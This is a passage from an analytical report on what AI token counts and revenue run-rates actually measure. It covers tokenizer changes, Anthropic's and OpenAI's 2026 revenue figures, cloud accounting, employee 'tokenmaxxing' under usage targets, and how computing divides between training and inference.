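### More tokens for the same request

A company can also change its token count by changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer and warned that the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens, depending on the type of content.

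Two outside checks found increases often near or above the top of that range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same set of instructions through both tokenizers and got 46% more tokens, but a long PDF gave only 8% more. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, looked at over a million requests from OpenRouter users who had switched from the previous model. OpenRouter's own count treats every four ordinary characters as one token for any model, so a change in the ratio of Anthropic's count to OpenRouter's points to the tokenizer. That ratio rose by 32% to 45%.

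Anthropic doesn't publish token totals, but if a company that does made the same change, its reported volume would rise by about a third with no additional requests. For comparison, Google's API rate has recently grown by around 40% a quarter.

The extra tokens take some computing to process, but much of the increase is in text that is already cached. For prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, Summerville found that 93% of the additional tokens came from the cache. Users' costs rose by 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts, less than the token count did. Anthropic said it changed the tokenizer to improve how the model processes text, so users may have benefited from the extra tokens, although they did not get a third more work from the model.

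The number of reasoning tokens can also rise without any decision by the user, so a rise is weak evidence that people are asking for more. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it also raised the default effort level in Claude Code, which makes the model reason more. A programmer who typed the same request the next day could have generated more tokens without knowing it. These extra tokens aren't necessarily wasted, since reasoning often improves the answer, and on one of Anthropic's internal coding tests the new model made better use of its tokens at every effort level.

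Image token counts are even harder to interpret. Willison found that a large screenshot came to 1,578 tokens with the older Claude model and 4,744 with Opus 4.7. The increase came from a higher limit on image resolution, and a small image produced almost the same number with both models. The newer model processes more detail, which helps with small print but makes little difference for a simple photograph. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead reduces the count by a factor of nine, by merging each three-by-three block of image features into one before the language model processes them. A separate part of the system has already processed the image in finer detail, and the token count doesn't include that computation.

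### Does Google's total measure computing instead?

In October 2025, Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The technology news site The Decoder argued in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* that this number reflects computing effort more than use or practical value. The article suggests that the main driver was probably Google's move to reasoning models, and cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor.

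That explanation is arithmetically possible. Google's total rose 2.7-fold between May and October 2025. If requests that made up a tenth of the May total had moved to a model that used 17 times as many tokens, the total would have risen 2.6-fold with no additional requests. This doesn't show that it happened. Google was also adding AI to its search engine during those months, and most of its tokens may be input from web pages rather than reasoning generated by the models. But The Decoder is right that the total doesn't show whether Google processed more requests or used more tokens per request.

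The total is less convincing as a measure of computing effort. At two operations per active parameter, 1.3 quadrillion tokens would take about 8 trillion trillion operations on a model with 3 billion active parameters and 83 trillion trillion on one with 32 billion. Google doesn't disclose how its traffic divides between small and large models, or how much of it is cached. Another Decoder article, *Token counts don’t reveal much about actual AI revenue*, criticizes Google's customer figures for not showing which models were involved or whether the tokens were input or output. Without that information, nobody outside Google can convert the total into an amount of computing.

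Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens for October 2025 may also represent less computing than it seems to. It works out to about 500 million tokens a second. At Epoch AI's calibrated speed, one rack running Kimi K2.6 handles about 3.6 million input and output tokens a second on requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. About 140 such racks could therefore process Google's total, and Nvidia had sold around 27,000 by the end of that year. Requests with 128,000-token prompts would need roughly three times as many racks. A real service would also need substantial spare capacity for busy hours, and Google mostly uses its own chips. Even so, processing 1.3 quadrillion text tokens a month could take a fairly small share of a large company's computing, or a much larger share if the models are bigger, the batches smaller and the answers longer.

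So the token total is an imperfect measure of computing as well as of use. It could rise because of more users, longer prompts, more reasoning, a new tokenizer or agents rereading their own sessions, and each of these affects the amount of computing differently.

### Two services with the same total

Two services could each report 100 trillion tokens a month. One might answer customers' questions about a fixed set of product manuals, using a small model that has nearly always processed the relevant pages before. The other might use a larger model to work on hard mathematics problems, with short questions as input and long chains of reasoning as output.

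| | Product manuals | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 32 billion |
| Cached input | 76 trillion tokens | none |
| New input | 19 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Output, including reasoning | 5 trillion tokens | 90 trillion tokens |
| Reported total | 100 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
| Operations, before attention | 0.14 trillion trillion | 6.4 trillion trillion |

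The mathematics service does about 44 times as much arithmetic. The gap in chip time is probably wider, because most of its tokens are output. If an output token takes 2.2 times as long as a new input token, as in DeepSeek's figures, and time otherwise rises in proportion to active parameters, the mathematics service needs over 70 times as much chip time. (As the energy measurements suggest, small models often don't use chips that efficiently, so the true ratio could be lower.)

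Now suppose one company owns both services. Over the next year, the manuals service doubles its token volume and the mathematics service shrinks by a tenth. The company can announce that its token volume grew by 45%, even though its chips do about 8% less arithmetic.

To make its total interpretable, a company would have to publish:

- new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output as separate counts;
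- the share of tokens that goes to each model, with each model's active parameters or at least a rough size class;
- the typical length of contexts and how widely it varies, since an average can hide a small number of very long sessions;
- separate counts for text, images, audio and video;
- the number of requests and, for agents, of completed tasks;
- the effect of any new tokenizer, measured by counting the same sample of traffic with the old and new versions;
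- the chip-hours or energy used to serve the tokens.

Chip-hours would be the most direct measure of computing, but they wouldn't show whether the work was any good. *Position* (2026), which proposes assessing inference by the energy used per token, argues that token output is comparable between systems only when the quality of answers and the standard of service are fixed. Companies can't easily reduce quality to one number, so even the full list would leave some room for disagreement.

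Companies have commercial reasons to keep model sizes and chip-hours private. Token counts by category would be much easier to publish, because companies already record them for billing. Google's API returns the number of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens with each response, so the company could presumably add them up for its API traffic. In February 2025, DeepSeek published one day's totals of uncached input, cached input and output tokens for its entire service.

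## What does a revenue run-rate measure?

Anthropic publishes no token totals, so outsiders have used its revenue run-rate to judge how fast customers are adopting its models. The run-rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and Anthropic has announced it every few months.

Until late 2026 they had to guess how the company calculated the figure. Its share prospectus, known as an S-1, gives the definition. As Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, explains, Anthropic annualises its usage fees and its subscription fees separately:

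run-rate = 13 × (usage fees for the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription fees for one month)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the first part covers almost exactly a year. Anthropic presumably chose 28 days because every such period contains four of each day of the week. Businesses use AI models more on working days, and the number of working days varies between calendar months.

On 31 October 2026 the formula gave about $81 billion. If usage fees made up 80% of that, roughly their share of revenue in the first half of the year, customers had spent about $5 billion on usage in four weeks and were paying about $1.35 billion a month in subscriptions.

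Multiplying by 13 magnifies anything unusual about those four weeks. If a customer spends an extra $100 million on a one-off project, the run-rate rises by $1.3 billion, and that increase disappears a month later. The filing warns that holidays can move the figure, and that it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. The run-rate also relies on internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

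### When use rises or falls

Suppose a company earns $100 million in revenue in December. Multiplying that by twelve gives a run-rate of $1.2 billion, but the company's revenue over the next year depends on what its customers do.

| Monthly change in revenue | Revenue over the next year | The run-rate was |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% a month | $873 million | 37% too high |
| Stays the same | $1,200 million | correct |
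| Grows 5% a month | $1,671 million | 28% too low |

If the company had already been growing by 5% a month, its revenue for the year that ended in December would have been only $931 million. A growing company's run-rate is therefore higher than its revenue for any completed year, and comparing that run-rate with another company's annual sales makes the growing company look bigger than it is.

Anthropic has grown much faster than 5% a month. Its run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, or about 39% a month. As a forecast for 2026, the $9 billion was far too low, since actual revenue passed that amount during the second quarter and reached $33.2 billion by the end of September. October's $81 billion run-rate would be too high an estimate, since revenue for the year would be about $53.5 billion if that pace held through December.

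### Bookings, revenue and cash

Bookings are the value of contracts customers have signed, including for services they haven't received yet. Some companies annualise recent bookings instead of revenue and call the result a run-rate, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out before the filing appeared.

Two imaginary customers show how the measures differ. One pays $1,200 on 1 January for a year's subscription. The other starts using the API on 4 January, runs up a $100 bill by the end of the month and pays it in February.

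| On 31 January | Subscriber | API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | $1,200 | none |
| Recognised revenue so far | about $100 | $100 |
| Cash received | $1,200 | none |
| Contribution to run-rate | $1,200 | $1,300 |

The API customer adds more to the run-rate than the subscriber does, although it has not committed to spending anything beyond the $100 it already owes. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from API customers who have made no commitment to future spending.

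Cash flow and profit can move very differently from revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and generated $3.93 billion of cash from operations, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Over the same period it reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of about $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge, unrelated to Claude usage, for the increased value of notes convertible into Anthropic shares.

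### Do Anthropic's run-rates match its accounts?

Anthropic announced most of its run-rates before it had published any accounts, but readers can check them against the S-1 and its amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16,286 million for the first half and $11,555 million for the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. It gives $16,956 million for the third quarter. The run-rates for late 2025 and April come from an Anthropic press release cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those for February and May come from Augment, and Ehsan calculated the September figure.

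| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | Revenue times four | Run-rates from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $9 billion (end of 2025), $14 billion (February), over $30 billion (April) |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (late May) |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | about $71 billion (30 September), about $81 billion (31 October) |

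The second quarter is the easiest to check. The four weeks before late May fall near the middle of the quarter, so their run-rate should be close to four times the quarter's revenue, and the two differ by less than 2%. For the first quarter, steady percentage growth from a $9 billion run-rate to a $30 billion one would have produced about $4.4 billion in revenue. Anthropic booked slightly more, which is expected because a run-rate is based on the past four weeks and so lags a growing business by about two weeks.

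The early announcements therefore seem to have been accurate and based on revenue rather than bookings. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, but Anthropic prepared them under accounting rules and is legally responsible for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

Quarterly revenue and the run-rate together show that growth had slowed considerably by the end of the summer, which neither measure shows alone. Third-quarter revenue grew 47% from the second quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before. A run-rate of $71 billion at the end of September implies revenue of about $5.9 billion for that month, which leaves $11.1 billion for July and August. Revenue per day in September was therefore only about 9% higher than in the previous two months, so most of the 47% increase must have happened between the middle of May and the end of July.

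Anthropic's run-rate rose 14% in October, a pace that would compound to 48% over a quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. The October figure is consistent with that, but it is only one month of data. Whether the slowdown reflects the quality of Anthropic's models is a separate question. The run-rate shows such changes in growth sooner than quarterly revenue does, but it is noisier.

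### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, so its figures come from journalists' sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) is a Bloomberg report based on what the company told investors on 10 November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) covers the same news and adds that second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion and the run-rate at the end of September was about $50 billion. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion.

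A few weeks earlier, on 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) had reported a much higher run-rate, saying that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (another name for a run-rate) was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Someone may have passed on a forecast as a current figure, or partners' sales may have been counted differently in the two figures.

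The quarterly revenue, once it came out, would have exposed the problem. A run-rate of $70 billion means revenue of $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together, or $2.1 billion a month, which is less than OpenAI earned per month in the second quarter. Its revenue would have had to fall during the summer and then nearly triple in September.

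Even the lower figure, $50 billion, implies that September brought in about $4.2 billion, over 40% more than the average for July and August. Such a rise is possible for a company whose enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter, but the run-rate could also include something that the quarterly revenue leaves out. The company hasn't published a definition of its run-rate, as Anthropic has, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

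The comparison between the two companies also depends on the measure used. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's, but its run-rate at the end of September was only 1.4 times OpenAI's, because OpenAI was growing faster by then.

### Who counts the cloud company's share?

Many customers reach a developer's models through a cloud company, which collects the payment and keeps part of it. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. Under gross accounting, the developer records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs. Under net accounting, it records $70 of revenue. It ends up with $70 either way. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether the developer controls the service before the customer receives it, so two companies with different contracts can use different methods and both follow the rules.

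According to 凤凰网, Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some partner channels. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that gross accounting inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that report net. This is a fair warning for comparing the two businesses, but the gross figure is arguably a better measure of use because it is closer to what customers spent.

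How much the difference matters depends on how many sales go through partners and how much the partners keep. If 30% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies and they kept 30% of the money from those sales, net accounting would lower its third-quarter revenue by 9%, to $15.4 billion, which is still about 50% more than OpenAI's. These percentages are illustrative, and the true correction could be several times larger. But to explain the whole gap, the correction would have to be $7 billion in one quarter, which seems a lot.

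Accounting can distort growth as well. If a net-reporting developer's customers switch from buying directly to buying through a cloud company, the developer's reported revenue falls even though they use as many tokens as before. A gross-reporting developer's revenue would not change.

Adding up the revenue of different AI companies can count the same spending twice. If a start-up sells a coding assistant for $100 and spends $60 of that on an AI developer's API, the two companies' combined revenue is $160, although the final customer spent only $100.

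### Price times quantity

For metered sales, where customers pay by the token, revenue and token counts have an exact relationship:

metered revenue = number of tokens × average price per token

If the number of tokens doubles while the average price per token falls by 40%, revenue grows by 20%, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Someone who knows only the revenue can't tell this apart from a 20% increase in tokens at the old price.

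*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new models reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, and growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. So lower prices explain very little of the slowdown from 144% to 47%.

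The $600 million doesn't cover every change in the average price. Even if list prices stay the same, the average falls when customers move to a cheaper model or when a larger share of their tokens comes from the cache. These shifts can lower the average far more than a price cut. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, reading an 8,000-token document and writing a 1,000-token summary costs 10.4 cents, or $11.56 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' example of a coding agent's request, with about 236,900 tokens, nearly all cached, would cost 7.5 cents, or about 32 cents per million tokens, which is about one thirty-sixth as much.

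Anthropic's revenue alone isn't enough to tell whether it processes more tokens than Google or fewer, because the estimate depends on the price per token. If 80% of its third-quarter revenue was metered, that part came to about $13.6 billion. At $11.56 per million tokens, that would represent about 0.4 quadrillion tokens a month, an eighth of the total that Google reported for May. At 32 cents per million, it would represent about 14 quadrillion a month, more than four times Google's total. The true number also depends on discounts and on how much customers use cheaper models.

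### Subscriptions

The identity does not hold for subscriptions, because subscribers pay the same amount however much they use, up to the plan's limits. A million people paying $20 a month bring in $240 million a year. If each starts using three times as many tokens, revenue stays at $240 million and the company earns a third as much per token. Usage can also fall without reducing revenue, since people often keep paying for a while after they stop using a service.

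This matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and the company has more than 100 million paying users. Its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. If consumer and enterprise revenue were each $5 billion that quarter, then enterprise revenue was $2.5 billion in the second quarter and consumer revenue was $4.2 billion, so consumer revenue grew by about 19%. That growth mostly reflects how many people subscribed and which plans they chose. Their use of ChatGPT could have grown much faster, or hardly at all.

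### A ceiling on Google's revenue

The price-times-quantity identity can also set a limit on revenue when a company publishes only tokens. Google had reported that about 150 of its cloud customers each used around a trillion tokens in a year. The Decoder's *Google leans on token metrics, not revenue* asks how much they could have paid at most. Google's highest price at the time was $15 per million tokens, for output from its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A trillion tokens is a million times a million, so a customer that bought nothing but this output would have paid $15 million:

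150 customers × 1,000,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $2.25 billion

That is less than 4% of the $60 billion that Google's cloud business was expected to earn in 2025. The article considers $2.5 million to $4.5 million per customer more realistic, since most tokens are cheaper than that, and puts the likely total at $450 million to $600 million. (Its own range per customer gives a slightly wider total, from $375 million to $675 million.)

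The method is sound, but the ceiling may be too low because it assumes that each customer used about a trillion tokens. In later statements, Google treated a trillion as a threshold that customers had passed, and by April 2026 some had passed ten trillion. If the 150 customers included a few that large, those few could have paid well over $15 million each.

The ceiling also covers only these 150 customers, but The Decoder takes the result as a sign that Google's customers are not deploying generative AI at scale. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's API was processing 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 3.7 quadrillion a year. The 150 customers' combined 150 trillion would be 4% of that. The API's total for the previous twelve months was lower because the rate had been rising quickly, but even if it was only a quarter of 3.7 quadrillion, 150 trillion would be about a sixth of it. Most of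 the API's tokens must have come from other customers, or from these customers using far more than a trillion each. Applying the $15 price to the whole API gives a ceiling of $55 billion a year, which is too high to be useful.

### What revenue adds to a token count

Revenue gives more weight to the tokens that cost customers more. On the Fable 5.2 price list, an output token counts 200 times as much as a cached one. This corrects some of the worst distortions in raw token totals, such as the repeated counting of tokens when agents reread their own sessions. Each dollar also shows that a customer agreed to pay, unlike a token in an automatic search summary.

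Customer figures published alongside revenue can show whether growth comes from new or existing customers. Net revenue retention compares what a group of existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Rijo reports that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means these customers' spending had grown about nine-fold. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelve-fold over the same year. If the two figures are comparable, roughly three quarters of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier.

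About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its own investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and investors may have reasons to buy that other customers don't. Revenue also doesn't show whether the price covered the cost of computing, or whether the customer got anything worthwhile for the money.

Revenue also leaves out almost all free use. Perhaps three quarters of the tokens that Google processes are outside its API, many of them in products that cost users nothing. Advertising may pay for some of these products, but Google's accounts don't show how much a search summary earns. Google earns no revenue when its own engineers use its models.

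## How much usage is subsidised, wasted or done to meet a target?

People and companies can use many tokens without getting much value from them. This has four main causes, which distort different figures.

| Cause | Who bears the cost | What it inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Free or flat-price access | The AI developer | Token counts, but hardly revenue |
| AI output that nobody requested | The product's owner | Token counts, and revenue if the owner buys the tokens from another company |
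| Agents that loop or retry needlessly | The customer, if it pays by the token | Token counts and revenue |
| Employees trying to meet a usage target | The employer | Token counts and revenue |

So although revenue leaves out most free use, it counts metered waste in full.

### Flat prices and unrequested output

Willison (2026) estimated in June that he was using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, while paying each $100. The companies didn't necessarily lose $900 each on him, since list prices can be well above the cost of computing. But he might well use fewer tokens if he had to pay for each one.

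*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes token prices in general as effectively subsidised by the companies that sell them. Anthropic's accounts suggest that any overall subsidy is small. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had operating losses of about $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. It would have covered all its operating costs, including research, by charging about 4% more, if customers had bought the same amount. Some individual plans could still lose a lot of money.

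Developers have been withdrawing some of the most generous deals. Large companies can no longer buy the plans that Willison uses, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot has tightened its limits and moved towards billing by the token, according to LeadDev. Budgets can also push people towards flat-price services. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes employees who draft ideas in Microsoft's unlimited Copilot chat to save their metered tokens for Claude or Codex.

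Google's search summaries are the main example of unrequested output, and Epoch AI thinks they probably make Google the largest producer of tokens. About three quarters of Google's tokens seem to come from outside its API, but that share includes the Gemini app, where people do ask for answers. Google's token count includes the summaries whether or not anyone reads them.

Unrequested output could soon become common in paid products too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the next phase to be "constant running proactive AI", which works without a prompt, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. Businesses that pay by the token would then pay for work that no employee asked for.

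### Wasteful agents

Agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, according to OpenRouter data in Duprey (2026), *Rise of the Machines*. Between February and August 2026, agent use on the platform rose from about 0.5 trillion tokens to 7.3 trillion, while human use rose to 1.4 trillion. Agents therefore accounted for 84% of tokens in August, but only about a quarter of requests if the 15-fold ratio held that month.

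Most of that difference may not be waste, because an agent may do far more work per request than a chatbot. Usage is wasted when an agent keeps retrying something that can't succeed, or when a cheaper method would have done the job. Shopify cuts off an employee's access when their spending spikes within a day, and restores it if the spike was deliberate. In *The Pulse*, the company's head of engineering said these cutoffs had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems.

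Other tasks are a poor use of an expensive tool. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) reports leaked audio from the consultancy Accenture in which a speaker names converting PDFs into presentation slides as a big source of token use.

### Three famous cases

The best-known case of heavy employee use is at Meta, where an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the ranking showed Meta's roughly 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

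60 trillion tokens ÷ 30 days ÷ 85,000 employees = about 23.5 million tokens per employee per day

That is around 18 million words of English, so nearly all of it must be text that agents read and reread. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, which would mean the average employee's agents write about a million tokens a day. Output is a much smaller share in SemiAnalysis' example of a coding agent's request, and at that ratio the agents would write only about 39,000 tokens a day. Usage also varied widely between employees, with the top user getting through 281 billion tokens in the 30 days, about 400 times the average.

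Estimates of the cost vary just as widely. Gergely estimates $900 million at list prices, or $15 per million tokens, but expects Meta pays much less. If nearly all the tokens were cached, as in SemiAnalysis' example, the same number of tokens would cost about $19 million at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta accounts for 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which would be roughly $120 million to $200 million a month at the late-May run-rate.

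Altman said that OpenAI's top internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. If each request were the size of SemiAnalysis' example, that would be one request every six seconds, day and night. Munis gives a figure of 210 billion tokens in a single week in March, which is more than two months' usage at Altman's rate. Both figures could be right if that week was exceptional.

The third case is Apple's daily AI allowance of $300 per person, which first appeared in an anecdote about its sourcing teams in Saleem, *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI*. Teams that spent far less than their budget were reportedly more likely to have requests to fill vacancies refused. Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) later reported a $300 cap for some engineers.

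An allowance of $300 a day comes to more than $6,000 over a month of working days, but most people may spend much less. Huang and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation, which puts average Claude Code spending at $150 to $250 per developer per month. Epoch AI's range for programmers' potential token demand goes up to 4 billion tokens a second, a figure based on the assumption that every programmer who uses AI daily spends the full $300. That figure is probably far too high as an estimate of current use.

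### Did the rankings cause the use?

Rankings and targets clearly caused some of the usage. Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and token use was one of hundreds of measures in its performance system, according to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

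Fear of looking idle can increase AI use, just as a prize can. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked an agent questions the documentation already answered, and had it prototype features they never meant to build, to avoid being seen as using too little AI. Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but some still thought managers were watching it, according to Fortune (2026).

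These accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous employees, so they can't show what share of use was padding. Sometimes the sums are small. Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $170 a month on two coding tools, and some met the target by asking the tools for software they would never release. Even if 10,000 engineers had wasted all $170 every month, the total would have been about $20 million a year, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue run-rate in May.

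Usage after companies removed the incentives is more informative, but there is little evidence about it. *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！* (卜) reports that Meta's 30-day total reached 73.7 trillion tokens before the employee took the ranking down in April. No comparable total has appeared since. *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* (张) reports that in June Meta told about 6,000 employees that its internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that it planned to introduce token budgets in 2027. So Meta still expected heavy use two months after the ranking was taken down.

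In September Meta also stopped using token counts to evaluate engineers. Employees told WIRED that week that their token consumption "continues to surge". This suggests that evaluations weren't the main reason for their usage, but a few days is too short to judge, and the employees were also starting to test a new agent called Hatch, which may have raised their usage.

### The reaction to the bills

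By the middle of 2026, many companies had moved from encouraging AI use to limiting it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Altman called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also repeats an AI consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would have been about 13% of Anthropic's revenue in May, or a larger share in an earlier month. By Huang and colleagues' estimate, the client would have spent at least two and a half times as much as Meta. The story could be true, but one unnamed consultant's account is not enough evidence for it.

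Axios also cites a survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain. The most common target was to cut costs by 11% to 20%, but nearly 40% of the companies that measured their results had saved 10% or less. (Axios applies the 40% to all the companies surveyed.) The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 14% saved more than 21%.

Despite these results, 90% of the companies were increasing their budgets. That could be reasonable, because lower costs are only one possible benefit of AI. But 44% planned to pay for new AI projects with savings from earlier automation programmes, and many of those savings were smaller than expected. Some of these budgets may therefore be hard to sustain.

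*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' use of AI by June. Uber had spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers. Uber probably wouldn't have set the limit that high if it thought the tools were nearly worthless.

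The cuts continued into the autumn. Apple lowered the cap for some engineers from $300 a day to $200 in October, and Bloomberg reports that the cap may go as low as $100 for some teams. Microsoft also introduced limits, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

Companies can also save money without using fewer tokens. One travel-technology company told Huang and colleagues that it had changed its default Claude model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet and expected to increase employees' budgets soon. Switches like this may partly explain why an index of the average price paid per million tokens fell in June, after more than doubling between December and May.

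### When investors pay for the tokens

Investors' money can subsidise usage. A developer can use the money it has raised to sell tokens below cost. A cloud company that has invested in a developer can also give start-ups free credits for the developer's models. The start-ups' requests then add to token counts, and also to the developer's revenue if the cloud company pays the developer for them.

AI developers' customers may themselves depend on investors. Suppose a start-up earns $3 million a year from a coding assistant and pays an AI developer $4 million for the tokens the assistant uses. People really are using the assistant, but investors are paying for at least a quarter of the tokens. If the funding stopped, the start-up would have to raise its prices by a third just to cover its token bill, and some of its customers would leave.

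Huang and colleagues say that demand is driven by coding and by venture-funded AI companies that build on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and that these companies' own revenue is accelerating. That makes the demand more secure only if their revenue is growing faster than their token bills. It is unknown how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue ultimately comes from investors. Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, accounted for 9% of its 2025 revenue, but an investor can also be an ordinary customer with a real use for the product.

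### Revenue after the cuts

Productive use can grow while wasteful use falls, and the third quarter of 2026 was an early test of whether it would. Revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI rose by nearly half from the second quarter. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Zhang's June article on Meta, had predicted that cost-cutting would make revenue fall at both companies.

Huang and colleagues, whose firm sells a model of this market to investors, had expected both companies' API businesses to keep adding revenue at the same monthly pace. Their forecast was closer to what happened. Anthropic's run-rate, which also includes subscriptions, rose by nearly $8 billion a month between the end of 2025 and late May, by about $6 billion a month from then until the end of September, and by $10 billion in October. Budget cuts may have helped slow growth over the summer, but they didn't stop it.

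These figures also limit how important padding could have been. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came from padded use, and all of it stopped before the third quarter. The remaining $9.2 billion would have had to grow by about 85% to reach the $17.0 billion that Anthropic reported. If the padding didn't stop, companies kept paying for it after they had started checking the bills, which is possible for a few months but becomes less likely with each new budget.

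A renewal at full price is better evidence of value than a first purchase, because the customer has seen the bills and the results. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in the year to September. But that year includes the height of tokenmaxxing, and some customers had discounts, so the budgets companies set for 2027 will be a better test of value.

### Telling durable use from padding

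Several observations would help to separate the two:

- **Use after a target ends.** If tools and prices stay the same, a sharp fall would suggest that much of the earlier use was padding.
- **Requests to exceed a cap.** At an aerospace manufacturer that Huang and colleagues interviewed, some heavy users spent a $250 monthly allowance in four days. If managers who pay the bill keep approving such requests, the work is probably worth the cost.
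- **The switch from flat to metered prices.** Subscribers who keep using as much when they pay for each token must value it at roughly that price.
- **Finished work per dollar.** Amazon has replaced its ranking with a measure of how regularly engineers use AI to produce useful code. Employees could game this too, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces.
- **Start-ups' own sales.** A start-up whose customers cover its token bill no longer needs investors to pay for its usage.
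- **Opting out of unrequested output.** If people can easily turn off search summaries and most leave them on, that is weak evidence that they find them useful. It would be stronger if they also chose to turn them on when the default was off.

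## How is computing divided between training models and running them?

People usually divide an AI company's computing into training and inference. Token counts and revenue reflect only the part of inference that serves customers, so judging what they reveal about a company requires knowing what the rest of its chips do. A division into four uses makes this easier:

- final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases;
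- research experiments, including small trial runs, failed ideas and models that never come out;
- internal inference, in which a company runs its own models, for example to write code for its engineers;
- customer inference, which answers requests from outside the company, paid or free.

R&D compute covers final training runs and experiments, along with any internal inference that supports research.

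### Inference inside research

Training models and running them overlap because a lot of research consists of running models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, just as it generates an answer for a customer. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 programming problems, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. That takes 64 billion output tokens, more than a third of what DeepSeek's service generated for all its users on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures.

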